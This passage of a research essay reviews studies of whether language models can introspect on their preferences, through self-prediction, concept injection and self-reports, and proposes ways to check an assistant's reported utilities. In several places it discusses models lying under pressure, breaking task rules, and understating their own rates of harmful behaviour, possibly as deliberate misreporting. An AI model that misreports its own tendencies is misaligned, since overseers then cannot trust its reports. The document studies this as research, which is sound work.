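If a model has private access to its own preferences, it should predict its own choices better than another model can, even when the other model has studied the same evidence. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) tested this by asking models how they would respond to hypothetical prompts. Some questions were trivial, such as what the second letter of the model's reply would be, and others were about choices, such as whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking option. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

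At first they did no better than someone who always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on thousands of examples of its own behaviour, trained a second model on the same examples, and tested both on new kinds of prompt:

| Model to predict | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
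| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

Both models show the advantage, so it can't come from one being more capable. More training examples didn't help GPT-4o catch up with Llama either, as its accuracy stopped improving at around 35% after about 10,000 examples.

Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training that included no questions about the model itself. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A fixed list of facts about itself, learned in the first round of training, would have been out of date. An experimenter could test preferences the same way, by shifting an assistant's choices from debugging to translating and checking whether its reports shift too.

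The model may have succeeded by self-simulation, in which it computes the answer it would give and then reports the property it was asked about. This would explain why the models couldn't predict features of long replies, such as the main character of a story they would write. Self-simulation would let an assistant report which job it would pick in a particular case, but the observer could learn that by offering it the choice. It wouldn't necessarily let the assistant report how heavily it weighs interest against difficulty.

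The advantage also disappeared when Binder and colleagues tested something closer to character: whether Llama would abandon an answer after a user's challenge or be swayed by a hint. Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) argues that an outside model is a fair comparison only if it closely resembles the model it is predicting. GPT-4o and Llama differ in their data and design, so each may be bad at predicting the other even if neither can introspect. Song, Mahowald and Hu tested 21 open models, including some that differ only in the random numbers used to start their training.

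The experimenters studied language, where they could read a model's knowledge directly. A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, so its internal preference between a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one is the difference between their log probabilities. The experimenters compared this difference with the model's answers to questions such as which sentence is better English. They made the same comparison for predictions of the next word.

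A model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of very different ones. But once Song and colleagues accounted for similarity, a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted another model's. For grammar, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within the same model. Most of the models still judged the sentences accurately, whether measured by answers or by probabilities, so they seem to use partly different knowledge to write sentences and to answer questions about them.

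The two sets of results are compatible, because Binder and colleagues found an advantage only after training models to predict themselves, and Song and colleagues did not train models this way. Comparing Llama with a close copy trained on the same examples of Llama's behaviour would better test whether the advantage comes from information available only to Llama. Grammar is also an imperfect stand-in for preference. Representing how probable a sentence is may be of little use to a model, but representing which job it is about to choose would be more useful.

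### Changing the internal state and asking about it

An experimenter can also change something inside a network and test whether the model can detect the change. Lindsey (2025) did this with several of Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He recorded a model's internal activity in response to a prompt about a word such as "dust" and subtracted its average activity for other words, which left a pattern that represents the concept. He told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its network, added the pattern on some trials, and asked whether it detected anything.

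With the injection at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named the right concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Injecting the same patterns did not make it answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result. Lindsey counted only trials in which the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, since it could otherwise have noticed the concept in its own reply.

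The model's ability to recognise the concept depended heavily on the question. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested it had recognised the concept. He describes the ability as highly unreliable.

Another of his experiments is closer to choice. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident, but it was more likely to accept the word as intended if he had also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activity. Its account of its intention therefore depended partly on its internal state before the reply. But when the model accepted the word as intended, its account was false, because he had written the word. A causal link to an internal state therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate report.

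In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) suggest that the models in the injection experiments may detect only that something is odd. They added a condition in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but nothing was injected. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B could tell injections from normal trials, much as Claude had, but they often described the obsessive prompts as injections too. Even when given a separate answer for manipulated text, the models couldn't reliably distinguish the two.

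They couldn't test Claude, whose reports may be more specific than those of the models they did test. Detecting an oddity can't by itself explain how Claude named the concept. However, Lindsey kept injecting the pattern while Claude wrote its reply, so Claude could have detected an oddity and then, when naming the thought, produced the word the pattern was pushing it towards.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels based on their own internal activity. In one, the labels recorded how strongly a model relied on a learned fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. Llama-3-70B had predicted these labels with 46% and 54% accuracy on two versions of the task, and Gemma-3-27B with 48% and 42%. A simple classifier that saw only the names involved scored 50% and 55% on Llama's labels, and 57% and 50% on Gemma's.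 The models could have predicted the labels from the words in the question, so their success wasn't evidence that they had private access to their internal activity.

The kind of introspection that interests Singh and colleagues requires more than private access. The model must also represent its own state as a state, in the way that "I am guessing" is about an answer. A rule that prints "my activity was altered" whenever a number passes a threshold could be accurate without representing anything in this way. Measuring utilities doesn't require settling whether the model has such a representation. A simple mechanism is enough if the report depends on the preference and continues to do so when the preference changes.

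### What models report about their ordinary behaviour

The experiments so far used unusual tasks or preferences that researchers had trained into the models. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models about their existing behaviour. The nine evaluations covered topics such as discrimination, lying under pressure and breaking the rules of a task. Blandfort and Pawar tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, for twelve versions in all.

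In one evaluation, the experimenters measured how often a model gave up a correct exam answer after a user objected, separately for each subject. The model then had to predict those rates. A model that knew itself would know in which subjects it gives way most often. The average correlations across all the evaluations were as follows:

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
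|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, given its record in similar situations | 0.19 |
| A separate model, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
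| Other models on themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| The measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

The model's predictions improved with more information, but even when it was given the exact questions, they fitted its own behaviour only slightly better than other models' behaviour (0.27 against 0.25). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models have a theory of how AI assistants behave but little knowledge of how they differ from other assistants.

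The models did have distinct tendencies to identify. Their behaviour followed a common pattern in some evaluations, such as exam accuracy, but differed greatly in others. Larger models were no better at identifying their own tendencies, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small improvement. There was a slight sign of self-knowledge when a model was given the exact questions, as its predictions then added a little to what the other models' behaviour already predicted (partial correlation 0.12).

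The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was that models given only a description predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Safety training could produce this bias even in a model with better information. Blandfort and Pawar can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

These results look much worse than the correlation of 0.54 for instilled weights, but the questions were different. Plunkett and colleagues asked how a model was weighing five attributes in its current decision. The weights have to affect the network's computation at that point, so a report could draw on them. Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates across many situations. They suggest that no single run of the network represents such a rate, because it only appears when someone adds up the results of many runs. If they are right, an assistant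 could be fairly good at reporting what it would choose now but be unable to summarise its habits.

### Measuring utilities by asking

A developer who wants to use an assistant's reports of its preferences should first compare a sample of them with its actual choices. Suppose the reports correctly predict 75% of its choices between pairs of jobs. If a similar assistant's reports about itself predict 73% of the first assistant's choices, the first assistant's reports add very little. The most useful pairs are those where the two assistants choose differently, because a general theory of AI assistants can't correctly predict both choices. The result applies only to the kind of question in the sample, since accurate reports about flats don't show that reports about being shut down are accurate.

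The form of the question also matters. Blandfort and Pawar got a correlation of 0.22 when they asked a model to compare two situations, and 0.04 when they asked for a rate in each. Comparisons may work better because the model doesn't have to report a bad rate. To test strengths of preference too, the observer could ask at what probability of A+ the assistant would switch between translating for certain and taking the lottery, then check the answer against its actual choices.

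The assistant should also be able to report that its choices vary. If it picks debugging 73% of the time, "I prefer debugging" leaves out information that a random utility model needs. Binder and colleagues found that trained models could provide some of this information, since their predictions reflected how often they gave other answers even though each training example gave only the most likely one. On one task, Llama's average error in these probabilities fell from 23 to 8.7 percentage points. The assistant also needs a way to report that it can't rank two jobs. A form that accepts only weights from −100 to 100 hides these gaps in its preferences, as forced choices do.

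Developers can train a model to report its preferences more accurately, but the training may also change those preferences. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models became better at predicting the behaviour in the records, but their behaviour also changed. If an assistant learns to report that it picks debugging 73% of the time, and the same training lowers the rate to 60%, its report describes its behaviour before the training. The developer therefore has to measure the assistant's choices again after every round of training.

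An assistant that has to reason from its preferences could use a record of its past choices instead of introspection. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, models predicted their own behavior better with such a record than from a description alone. A separate model made better use of the same record, so the assistant might do better still with utilities that an observer has fitted to its choices.

### When reports and choices disagree

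Suppose the assistant reports that it prefers debugging, but it chooses translating in most of the observer's questions. It may be ignorant of its preference, like the early copy of Qwen3. It may have a preference for debugging in some contexts and for translating in others. Or it may have no stable preference for the report to match. The observer can separate these explanations by repeating both the choices and the report with different wordings, positions and roles:

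| Choices | Reports | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Translating about 80% of the time in every context | Debugging, or a different job each time | Ignorance, or a trained answer |
| Translating when it works alone, debugging in a chat | Debugging, when asked in a chat | A preference that depends on context |
| Whichever job comes first, or an even split | Debugging | No stable preference, or near-indifference |

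In the first case, the observer can fit a utility function and ignore the report. Asking about assistants in general may help identify a trained answer. If the assistant predicts that other assistants would choose translating but denies that it would do so itself, it may have learned to avoid an answer that sounds bad. Letting it reason before it reports could also help, since that seems to have improved the reports of the early Qwen3 copies.

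If a model's preferences depend on context, its report may be accurate for the conversation in which the observer asked for it. Plunkett and colleagues' models had a different utility function for each of 100 characters, so a question that didn't name a character would have had no single right answer. The observer should therefore ask for the report when the model is in the same role and mode as when it made the choices.

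If the assistant's choices split evenly, the observer should run the small-improvement test before concluding that there is no preference. If the test suggests a gap in the assistant's preferences, its confident report that it prefers debugging is probably false, because it has no ranking to describe.

Measurement error can also produce a mismatch. Fifty choices per character give only approximate weights, so even a model with perfect self-knowledge would not get a correlation of 1. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the highest score that a perfect predictor could reach in each test. When the models were given the exact questions, their predictions about themselves reached a median of 27% of that limit, so measurement error explains only part of their poor results.

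Even when a model's reports match its choices, it may have inferred the right answers from what it knows about other models. Its reports could then fail in exactly the cases where it differs from them. Accurate reports of choices also don't necessarily predict how hard the model will work for an outcome. Zhou and Ackerman found that the outcomes models favoured in paired choices didn't improve the models' writing.
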